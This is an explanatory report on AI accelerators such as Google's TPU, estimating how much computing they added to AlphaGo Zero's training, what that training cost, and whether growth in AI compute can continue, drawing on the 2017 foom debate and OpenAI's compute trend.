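# Neural-network chips after AlphaGo Zero: how much computing they added and whether its growth can last

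## The debate of 2017 and the claim about chips

A neural-network chip is a processor that trades generality for speed at one kind of arithmetic. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers, and most of the work of training or running one consists of multiplying large tables of numbers together. An ordinary central processor (CPU) does this slowly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first sold for video games that does many calculations at once, is much faster. In the mid-2010s Google built the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed only for neural networks. Engineers call all such chips accelerators.

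In October 2017 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go on TPUs, without human examples, and played it better than any earlier program. For AI forecasters, the result raised the question of whether the new chips had given the field several doublings of computing at once and, if so, whether doublings could continue at that pace. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from conflating the speed of a chip, the computing that a dollar buys and the computing used in the largest training run, which grow at different rates.

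### What AlphaGo Zero was

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and there are far too many possible games for a computer to search them all. Earlier versions of AlphaGo coped with this by first imitating human players. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero did not imitate human players. Two of its makers, Silver and Hassabis (2017), write in *AlphaGo Zero* that it began with completely random moves and learned only from games against itself.

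*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the training loop. A single network takes in the board and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated lines of play. How often the search visits each move determines a second set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own, and the program uses this second set to choose its move. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets to learn from. Earlier versions had needed two networks, some hand-built features of the board, and fast random playouts to the end of the game.

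After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. It played on one machine with 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Training AlphaGo Zero required far more chips than the 4 it used to play.

Silver and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on how much of the improvement came from hardware. They trained four networks on the same set of games, varying only the design. Moving to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, raised playing strength by over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the two older networks into one added around 600 more. For comparison, the final AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. So network design mattered a lot with the hardware held fixed. But the games came from AlphaGo Zero's own self-play, so the big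 training run had already happened, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same design would have reached that strength on weaker machines.

Silver and Hassabis credit the program's growing efficiency to "hardware gains and more recently algorithmic advances", and their chart of power ratings fits that order. The rating falls from over 40,000 watts for an early version on 176 GPUs to roughly 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee on 48 TPUs, a drop that came with new chips. It falls steeply again for the two later versions, which ran on 4 TPUs each, and that drop came mostly with new algorithms.

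### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing since 2008 about whether a single AI project could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could happen. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms supplying each other with specialized parts and knowledge, so that no one system would advance faster than the whole economy. A book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues collects the earlier posts from the debate.

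Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the new program as evidence for his side. He argued that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and the program had improved. It needed no market of suppliers, since its design was simpler than its predecessors'. And in about two years, computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to leaving professionals far behind, without any AI improving its own code. Yudkowsky mentions at the start that AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs, but he offers hardware as an explanation in only one later sentence. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, the reason was either that Google had TPUs "that aren't generally available", or that DeepMind had a silo of expertise in using existing ideas, or both.

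Hanson's reply did not mention chips. He granted that architecture can matter a great deal for a simple tool, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as the latest of many simple, general and sometimes superhuman tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. But he doubted that a few such tools would suffice for tasks as varied as those of the world economy. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He therefore considered the discovery of one more good tool weak evidence about whether some last tool would let its owner overtake everyone. He thought the complexity of systems that are already strong and broad, arguably including the human brain, would be better evidence.

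Yudkowsky's remark about TPUs fits poorly with his own argument. If access to chips was the obstacle, DeepMind's lead was weaker evidence for the power of a simple architecture, and the lead would shrink once others could rent or build something comparable. Google had already announced a rental service, Cloud TPU, by June 2017. One test of the remark is whether people without Google's chips could rebuild the program.

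Others gave the hardware much more of the credit. In December 2017 DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess, in a program called AlphaZero, and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. Current Analysis' *The Chess Dominance of Google's AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips* (2017) attributed the mastery of chess to the "sheer, brute force" of 5,000 TPUs. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post, writing as gjm, tried to estimate how much the hardware mattered. By his rough count, AlphaZero had about 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power during play, and he guessed that each doubling of speed was worth 20 Elo points to Stockfish. A factor of 5,000 is about 12 doublings, so equal hardware might have been worth some 240 points to Stockfish, more than AlphaZero's actual margin of about 100 points (28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games). The calculation equates TPU arithmetic with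 CPU instructions, a step he himself called naive. Stockfish could not have used a TPU anyway, because its search consists of branching decisions and a TPU is good at almost nothing except multiplying matrices.

### The claim in four premises

Out of such explanations comes a forecast:

1. Chips designed only for neural networks gave AI several doublings of computing within a few years.
2. Manufacturers made these chips with standard fabrication methods, so the gain came from design.
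3. Designers can take a gain of this kind only a limited number of times.
4. Growth in the computing available to AI must therefore slow.

The argument seems to have no single author. Raemon (2018), in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, makes only the related point that chips like TPUs may let AI get further by brute force before anyone finds the best algorithms. Constantin wrote *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) nine months before AlphaGo Zero and does not discuss specialized chips, but her post helps explain why the forecast would matter. She found that exponential growth in hardware had produced only roughly linear growth in AlphaGo's Elo. If strength tracks the number of doublings, it grows faster while hardware doubles faster, and progress slows again when the doublings do.

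The third premise, at least, was stated clearly early on. A week after Google revealed the TPU in May 2016, Babcock, in *What Google's TPUs Mean for AI Timing and Safety*, described the chips as "a one-time gain that can't be repeated". He concluded that forecasters who had extrapolated from the very fast progress of the past year should now expect advanced AI later, because part of that progress had a cause that would not recur, while those who had extrapolated from the long-run trend in hardware should expect it sooner, because the chips had added a gain on top of that trend.

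**Premise 1** is about measurement. The number of doublings in a gain is its base-2 logarithm, so a 30-fold gain is log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 doublings. Google's announcement, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016), reported a tenfold improvement in performance per watt and equated it to roughly three generations, or seven years, of Moore's law. That comparison is fair, since tenfold is 3.3 doublings, which take 6.6 years at two years each, but it concerns electricity and doesn't directly measure price. Slides on the TPU by Phelps, Ross and colleagues (2017) give a goal of cutting the total cost of owning and running the hardware tenfold relative to GPUs or CPUs. But that goal was for inference, the running of a finished network, and AlphaGo Zero raised a question about training. Tests of the same network on a TPU and on the best GPU of the same year would confirm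 the premise if the TPU-to-GPU ratio were four or more for both training and inference, and would refute it if the ratio were near one.

**Premise 2** depends on the difference between a better design and smaller parts. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years; Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, adds the condition "for the same price". Phelps and colleagues note that if a transistor's width shrinks by a factor of n, about n² times as many fit on a chip, so doubling the number requires shrinking the width by a factor of only about 1.4.

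The TPU's advantage had another source. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, and Jouppi explains that lower precision takes fewer transistors per operation, so the same silicon can do more operations per second. Babcock inferred the rest. A GPU gains on a CPU by replacing most of the circuitry for branching decisions with circuitry for arithmetic. But a GPU of 2016 still had a lot of circuitry that neural networks didn't need, such as the 64-bit arithmetic units in Nvidia's newest design, which had one for every two 32-bit units. A TPU could leave these out, along with circuits for trigonometry and probably division. Babcock was not sure that these savings were enough for a tenfold gain. The premise holds if the TPU's transistors were no smaller than those of the chips it outperformed. If they were smaller, some of the gain came from better fabrication.

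The intuition behind **premise 3** is that a designer can remove a useless circuit only once. The limit is clearest for numerical precision, where going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers uses up two halvings and leaves only three before a single bit. But the phrase "a limited number of times" is vague, because a series of one-time gains is hard to distinguish from a trend if designers keep finding them. The move from CPUs to GPUs was also a one-time gain, an immediate several-fold increase in speed according to the essay *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, and the TPU came after it. The premise is right if the improvement between successive generations of accelerators shrinks toward what extra and faster transistors would deliver by themselves. If designers are still finding large extra gains a decade later, the premise fails, at least for forecasting.

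**Premise 4** had some contemporary support. Grace (2017) tentatively found that the price of computing was falling more slowly than usual, but warned of unresolved confusions in the data. By contrast, MIT Technology Review's *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (2017) reported a chart from Nvidia's chief executive on which GPU performance kept rising exponentially as CPU gains slowed. A lasting slowdown in growth after the first accelerators had spread would favor the premise, and steady growth would count against it. But a slowdown alone would not prove its cause. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds one in the largest training runs once it sets aside AlphaGo Zero and a sister program as outliers, but lacks the information to explain it.

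The argument also has a logical gap. If its first three premises are true, chips will at some point stop improving through specialization. But the computing used in AI need not grow more slowly, because people can buy more chips.

### Compute, price-performance and spending

Researchers use "compute" to mean the number of arithmetic operations a calculation takes, or the capacity to perform them. The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measures large training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

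Price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and it depends on whether the price is for the chip, the whole server, or an hour's rental. Studies often report it as FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. A $10,000 chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second provides 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Over three years at full speed, it provides about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. FLOP/s per dollar and total FLOP per dollar grow at the same rate as long as chips last as long and are used as heavily as before.

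The quantities fit together in an identity:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

Take logarithms to base 2 and the product becomes a sum, so that doublings of training compute equal doublings of spending plus doublings of price-performance. If each quantity grows exponentially with doubling time T, it doubles 1/T times a year, and therefore

1/T(compute) = 1/T(spending) + 1/T(price-performance)

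Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or twice a year. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically use, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price Performance* gives a doubling time of 2.07 years, or 0.48 doublings a year. Spending must account for the other 1.52 doublings, about three quarters of the total, which means it doubled about every eight months. Each year, price-performance grew 1.4-fold and spending 2.9-fold, which together make the fourfold growth in compute. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's faster estimate of compute growth, and infers that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

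If premise 4 came true in its harshest form, price-performance would stop improving altogether. Training compute would still double every eight months, instead of every six, if spending kept growing at its previous rate. If spending froze and chips kept improving, the doubling time would stretch to 25 months. As a forecast about the largest training runs, the chip claim therefore needs a further premise about spending, which none of the four provides. It works better as a forecast about price-performance, and the two forecasts converge in the long run because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

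The identity also shows why people could disagree about the size of the original gain. Suppose the new chips had made computing 30 times cheaper, which is 4.9 doublings. GPUs normally took 2.07 years per doubling, so they would have needed about ten years to improve that much. Training compute was doubling every six months, so it would have grown by the same factor in about two and a half years.

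Better software also increases effective compute, which is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the training needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 it took 44 times fewer operations, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain in hardware over the same years, so together the two gains would have made a fixed budget go almost 500 times as far on this one task. Progress may be faster for language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute required halves about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Even a 22-month halving would be slightly faster than the 2.07-year doubling in GPU price-performance. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running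 AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the underlying compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

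## What AlphaGo Zero's training used and cost

### How many chips

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself. Reporters often assumed that the four TPUs it used in matches had also generated those games. Scientific American wrote that the program's training "involved four TPUs", and Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017) cited the same four chips as evidence that the result didn't come from brute computing power.

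Silver and colleagues don't give the number of self-play machines, but other numbers in their paper imply it. In the three-day run the program played 4.9 million games and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. One machine can make 648,000 moves in 72 hours at that speed, enough for about 3,000 games, so a great many searches must have run at once:

searches at once = games × moves per game × seconds per move ÷ seconds in the run

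*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a blog post from March 2018, estimates that self-play used 1,595 machines, assuming an average of 211 moves a game. The estimate would be about 1,510 with 200 moves and about 1,890 with 250. The true average number of moves could be lower, because the program resigned games it was clearly losing.

Nearly all of the computing went into these self-play games. Learning ran on 64 GPUs, which processed 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions. Self-play required up to 1,600 network evaluations for each of about a billion moves. Even if learning from a position takes three times as much computing as evaluating it, learning took less than 1% of the total. DeepMind also tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best one so far, which added about 6% to the number of games.

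The number of TPUs each search used is less clear. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes four, as in match play, for a total of 6,380 TPUs. The essay *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017) makes nearly the same calculation with one TPU per search and gets about 2,000. It reports that Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, confirmed that total.

AlphaZero, the successor that also played chess, helps to decide between them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) does give the number of self-play chips, which was 5,000 first-generation TPUs. These played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, at 0.2 seconds a move. If each search had used four chips, there would have been time for only 36 moves a game, which is far too short for Go. With one chip per search there was time for 146, which is plausible if the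 losing side resigned early. The same calculation gives ordinary lengths for the other two games, 92 moves for chess and 112 for shogi (Japanese chess), counting both players' moves. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations in 0.2 seconds and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 in 0.4, so both ran 4,000 a second. AlphaGo Zero therefore probably used one chip per search too.

On paper, a single first-generation TPU was fast enough to run a search with the smaller AlphaGo Zero network. That network had about 40 main layers. Each layer computed 256 numbers at each of the board's 361 points, and each number depended on a 3 × 3 × 256 block of the previous layer. That comes to 213 million multiplications and as many additions per layer, or about 17 billion operations for the whole network. At 4,000 evaluations a second, one search needed 68 trillion operations per second. Google's engineers put the chip's peak at 92 trillion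 8-bit operations per second, so it would have had to run at about 74% of its peak. A single second-generation chip, with a peak of 45 trillion, would have been too slow.

The best estimate is that the three-day run used 1,500 to 2,000 first-generation TPUs. The figure of 6,380 is probably about four times too high.

### What it cost

Google began renting TPUs to the public in February 2018 for $6.50 an hour each. At that rate, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that 6,380 TPUs running for 72 hours would cost $2.99 million. The estimate would be about $3.5 million with 250 moves a game instead of 211.

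The commonly quoted figure of $35 million comes from the same post and covers a second, longer run. After the three-day experiment, DeepMind trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games. The post assumes that the deeper network took twice as long over each move, 0.8 seconds, which implies 1,416 machines. Running them for 960 hours, with four TPUs in each, would cost $35.4 million, nearly twelve times as much as the short run. But the post opens by giving $35 million as the cost of replicating "the experiments" in the paper, which may be why readers attached the number to the three-day run. The 0.8 seconds is a guess. When Silver and colleagues rated successive versions of the deeper network, they allowed 0.4 seconds a search. If self-play was as quick, the estimate falls to about $18 million.

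Both estimates also contain a pricing error. Google charged $6.50 an hour for a "Cloud TPU" board with four chips (InfoQ, 2018), but the post applied that price to each chip. Counting boards instead lowers the cost to about $750,000 for the three-day run and $8.8 million for the 40-day run. One board per search is a reasonable allowance for an outsider repeating the work, since a search needed 68 trillion operations per second and a board's peak was 180 trillion.

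DeepMind itself paid for hardware rather than rent. Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reported that AlphaGo Zero required four TPUs, "which Hassabis estimated to be US$25 million of hardware". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, can hardly have meant four chips, at over $6 million each, when Google was soon renting out four for $6.50 an hour. He presumably meant the machines used in training. Ryan Carey, in a guest post for AI Impacts, quotes another report in which Hassabis put the training hardware at as much as $35 million and added that other DeepMind projects used it too. That figure matches an outsider's $35 million estimate of 40 days' rent only by coincidence, because it is the purchase price of shared machines.

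AlphaGo Zero's training cost should include only part of the machines' price, because DeepMind also used them for other work. According to the American Go Association, Hassabis explained that training ended while AlphaGo Zero was still improving because "We needed the computers for something else." AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* usually assumes that hardware lasts three years. On that assumption, the 40-day run took up 3.7% of the hardware's life, or $0.9 million to $1.3 million of its $25 million to $35 million price. The three-day run accounted for less than $100,000. These figures exclude electricity, salaries and failed attempts.

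Carey estimated that the whole experiment, including preliminary runs, cost $10 million, and he used this figure as the starting point for a forecast of AI spending. In one calculation, he took the $35 million of hardware, allowed for its use by other projects, and added electricity, which gave $10 million to $30 million. In another, he took the $35 million of rent and guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of its public prices, which gave about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole experiment.

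The first method attributes to AlphaGo Zero a large share of the cost of machines that later did other work. The second repeats the mistake about the four-chip board. Correcting it puts the final run at about $0.9 million, close to the estimate based on hardware wear. His $10 million is probably too high, unless the preliminary runs together were much bigger than the final one. The difference matters to the debate about chips mainly because a cheaper run leaves more room for spending to grow.

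### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 OpenAI published estimates of the computing used to train well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, the last point in the trend. It included systems that had used a lot of computing for their time. OpenAI considered training compute a better guide to the strength of the best models than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data center.

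They had two methods. The first, which they preferred, was to count operations. A network's design determines how many multiply-and-add steps it takes to process one example. Each step counts as two operations, and learning from an example costs about three times as much as processing it, because the network has to run forward to produce an answer and then backward to work out the corrections. So:

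training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

Training one version of ResNet, an image classifier, took about 0.12 petaflop/s-days. This estimate is based on 11.4 billion multiply-adds to run the network once on an image, 1.2 million training images and 128 passes through them.

The second method was for papers that described the hardware but not enough of the calculation:

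training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second. At 33% utilization, that chip time gives an estimate of 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, while counting AlexNet's operations gives 0.0054. The two methods agree less closely for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. Counting operations gives 22 petaflop/s-days, and chip time gives 31. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3, and confirmed most of its estimates with the researchers who had done the work.

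Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the figure Carey uses. That is about 300,000 times AlexNet's total. The increase amounts to about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years before 2012. At that pace, compute would have grown only about sixfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

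The stated error makes little difference to a trend this steep. If the first estimate were too low by a factor of three and the last too high by the same factor, the computing used would still have doubled 15 times, about once every four months. The choice of systems matters more. OpenAI does not show its calculation for AlphaGo Zero. The largest training run for which it does, that of a translation system, used 79 petaflop/s-days, 1/24 as much as AlphaGo Zero. The chart also leaves out research that needed little computing. OpenAI lists some in an appendix, including *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. Training the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 as much as AlphaGo Zero.

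OpenAI attributed the growth partly to GPUs and TPUs, but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Before 2012, few people trained networks on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it examined used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large results used 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more brought diminishing returns because there was a limit to how many examples a network could usefully learn from at once. In 2016 and 2017, new methods, TPUs and faster connections between chips raised that limit. Self-play is extremely easy to spread across many chips because thousands of games can run at the same time without waiting for one another.

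OpenAI thought the trend would probably continue in the short term. Startups were designing AI chips intended to perform many more operations per watt, and rearranging existing hardware might make it cheaper. Researchers could also combine methods for using many chips, for instance by searching over network designs while training each design on many machines. Spending could grow too. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy (well below Hassabis's figures), while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Because most neural-network computing went into running finished models, companies already owned or could afford many more chips than those runs used.

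However, OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit the efficiency of each one. It concluded that nobody should be confident of a slowdown in the next few years, and that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last. The largest training runs kept growing after 2018, but more slowly.

### Where the 18 doublings came from

OpenAI didn't say how much of the 300,000-fold rise came from faster chips. That share would help test the claim that specialized chips gave AI several doublings at once. OpenAI's second formula allows a rough estimate, because the doublings in chip speed, chip numbers, running time and utilization add up to the total. The split below is this report's own calculation from published figures.

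OpenAI's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days fits AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run better than its three-day run. Counting operations, as in OpenAI's first method, gives about 3,900 petaflop/s-days for the 40-day run and about 330 for the three-day run. Only the first is within a factor of 3 of OpenAI's figure. Even 6,380 first-generation TPUs running at full peak for three days would have fallen just short of 1,860. The 300,000-fold rise in training compute since AlexNet therefore ends at the 40-day run. The three-day run used about 56,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 15.8 doublings.

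Take the 40-day run on first-generation TPUs, with four to a search. A peak of 92 trillion operations per second is 58 times that of AlexNet's graphics card, which is 5.9 doublings. Going from two chips to 5,670 is 11.5 doublings. That leaves about one for running time and utilization together: the run lasted seven times as long as AlexNet's, but the chips must have worked at a much smaller fraction of their peak. Other assumptions give other splits:

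| Run | TPU generation | TPUs | Faster chips | More chips | Time and utilization | Total doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | first | 5,670 (four per search) | 5.9 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| 40 days | second | 5,670 (four per search) | 4.8 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 18.3 |
| 40 days | first | 1,420 (one per search) | 5.9 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 18.3 |
| 3 days | second | 6,380 (four per search) | 4.8 | 11.6 | −0.7 | 15.8 |
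| 3 days | first | 1,600 (one per search) | 5.9 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 15.8 |

(Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly to the total.)

The rows with one first-generation chip per search fit the evidence from AlphaZero best. If the deeper network took 0.4 seconds a move instead of 0.8, one doubling in each 40-day row would shift from chip numbers to utilization. But in every version, faster chips account for five or six doublings, about a third of the total, and chip numbers account for nine to twelve. Most of the growth came from buying or borrowing more hardware, as OpenAI had judged.

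Specialized chips account for only some of the five or six doublings, because GPUs also improved in the several years between AlexNet's graphics card, the GTX 580, and 2017. InfoQ gives a peak of about 21 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's P100, the GPU that Google rented out alongside its TPUs, which is 3.7 doublings above the GTX 580. The second-generation TPU's peak is 1.1 doublings above the P100's, and the first-generation TPU's is 2.1 doublings above it. Some of the gain at each step comes from less precise arithmetic, since the GTX 580's peak is for 32-bit numbers, the P100's for 16-bit and the first TPU's for 8-bit.

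On these specifications, the switch from GPUs to TPUs accounts for only one or two of the 18 doublings. A dollar spent on rental bought nearly twice as much peak speed on a Cloud TPU as on a P100, but AI Impacts judged that the TPU still didn't match the cheapest GPUs in operations per dollar.

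## Measurements of the first dedicated neural-network chips

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU and compares it with a CPU and a GPU that the company was using at the time. Specifications give only a chip's peak speed, but Google's engineers also measured how fast the TPU ran the company's own networks. Their results bear on the first two premises of the chip argument, that the new chips gave AI several doublings of computing and that the gain came from design.

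### How the first TPU worked

Google had considered special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare capacity in its data centers. In 2013 the company projected that it would have to double those data centers if each user used voice search for three minutes a day. It then designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. The chip handled only inference, and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

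Each layer of a network multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the products. Almost all the work therefore consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, many millions of times.

The TPU performs this step in a square grid of 256 by 256 units, 65,536 in all, which multiply 8-bit whole numbers. A calculation goes as follows:

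1. The chip loads one weight into each unit, where it stays while many inputs pass through.
2. Inputs enter at the left edge, and each moves one unit to the right at every tick of the chip's clock.
3. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the sum arriving from the unit above, and passes the new sum down.
4. Sums leave the bottom of the grid, 256 at each tick.
5. Another circuit applies the layer's last operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and stores the results on the chip as inputs for the next layer.

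The clock ticks 700 million times a second, and each of the 65,536 units does one multiplication and one addition per tick. The peak is therefore 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations per second.

Engineers call this kind of grid a systolic array, and the idea dates from around 1980. The grid saves energy because fetching a number usually takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. An 8-bit addition takes about 0.03 picojoules, while an ordinary processor uses about 6 picojoules to read its registers, the small memories next to its arithmetic units. In the grid, the chip reads each input once and 256 units use it.

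Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy and chip area. A multiplier works much like long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to a quarter. The TPU accordingly runs at a quarter of its 8-bit speed when both numbers have 16 bits. The saving is larger still compared with floating-point arithmetic, which GPUs used. Multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them can take 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area.

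The chip also has 28 mebibytes of memory, 3.5 times as much as the GPU in Google's comparison. Intermediate results can stay in this memory between layers. Accessing memory outside the chip would use over 1,000 picojoules, tens of thousands of times as much energy as an 8-bit addition.

The last saving comes from omitting the circuits that a CPU uses to predict which branch a program will take, reorder its instructions and keep copies of recently used data. The TPU can do without them because a network's operations come in a known order. The server that hosts the TPU sends it instructions, so it doesn't have to fetch them, and a single instruction can keep the grid busy for hundreds of clock cycles. Control circuits occupy 2% of the TPU, compared with about 30% of an Intel CPU core of the same period.

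### Speed and power on Google's networks

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95% of the work Google's TPUs did in July 2016. Two were fully connected networks, in which every output of a layer depends on every input (61% of the work). Two were recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences (29%), and two were convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images or on game boards (5%). One of the convolutional networks came from AlphaGo. It was almost certainly the smaller one, because the other has the many layers of Inception, an image classifier.

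The figures below compare one TPU chip with one Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two GPU chips on Nvidia's K80 graphics card. Fabrication processes are named by a length in nanometers, and a smaller number means smaller transistors.

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication process | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Chip area | 662 mm² | 561 mm² | under 331 mm² |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 1.3, floating-point | 2.8, floating-point | 92, 8-bit |
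| Memory bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Measured power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |

The TPU's lead over the GPU varied from nothing to sixtyfold:

| Network | GPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (GPU = 1) | Doublings over the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Fully connected, second | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 5.9 |
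| Recurrent, first | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Recurrent, second | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Convolutional, first (AlphaGo) | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 4.7 |
| Convolutional, second | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 | 3.9 |

The study's best-known result is that the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than its contemporaries and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The lower number in each range is roughly its lead over the GPU and the higher number its lead over the CPU, so the ranges don't express uncertainty. In doublings, the TPU led the GPU by 3.9 in speed and 4.9 in operations per watt, and led the CPU by 4.9 and 6.4.

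The per-watt figures exclude the power used by the host server, which the TPU needs to run. With the server included, the TPU's lead in performance per watt falls to 16-fold over the GPU and 34-fold over the CPU, or 4.0 and 5.1 doublings. In 2016, Jouppi had announced a smaller gain, equivalent to about three generations of Moore's law.

The AlphaGo network ran on the TPU at 86 trillion operations per second, 93% of the chip's peak, which makes it plausible that a single TPU could run one of AlphaGo Zero's searches at 74% of its peak. But four of the six networks left most of the grid idle because the TPU's outside memory could not deliver weights fast enough. At full speed the grid performs 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, but the memory delivers only 34 billion one-byte weights per second, so the chip has to use each weight about 1,350 times after fetching it to keep the grid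 busy. With the first fully connected network, the chip processed 200 examples at a time and used each weight only 200 times per fetch. That limited it to 15% of its peak, or about 14 trillion operations per second, and it achieved 12.3 trillion.

This study supports the second premise. The TPU and the K80 were both made with a 28-nanometer process, and the CPU had smaller transistors than either. The TPU was also at most 59% of the K80's size. The TPU's lead therefore came from its design, not from better or more plentiful silicon.

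### How fair the comparison was

The K80 was a weak comparison for the TPU. It could not do 8-bit arithmetic, and Google ran it below its maximum clock speed because running it faster would have required more power and cooling. The engineers tried the faster setting on only one network, which ran 1.4 times as fast and used 1.3 times as much power. Jouppi, Young, Patil and colleagues (2018) still defend the K80 as the right choice in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*. Nvidia had announced it six months before Google installed the TPU, and cloud companies took 5 to 25 months to offer a new GPU to customers. Some newer GPUs did not check their internal memory for errors, so Google could not use them in its data centers.

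Comparing the TPU with the K80 is a good way to judge it against what Google could have bought in 2015. A forecaster also needs to compare it with the next GPUs to estimate how much it added to the progress GPUs were making anyway. Nvidia's P40, made with a 16-nanometer process, could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The TPU's peak speed was 33 times the K80's but only twice the P40's. Per watt of rated power, it was still 6.5 times the P40's, a lead of 2.7 doublings.

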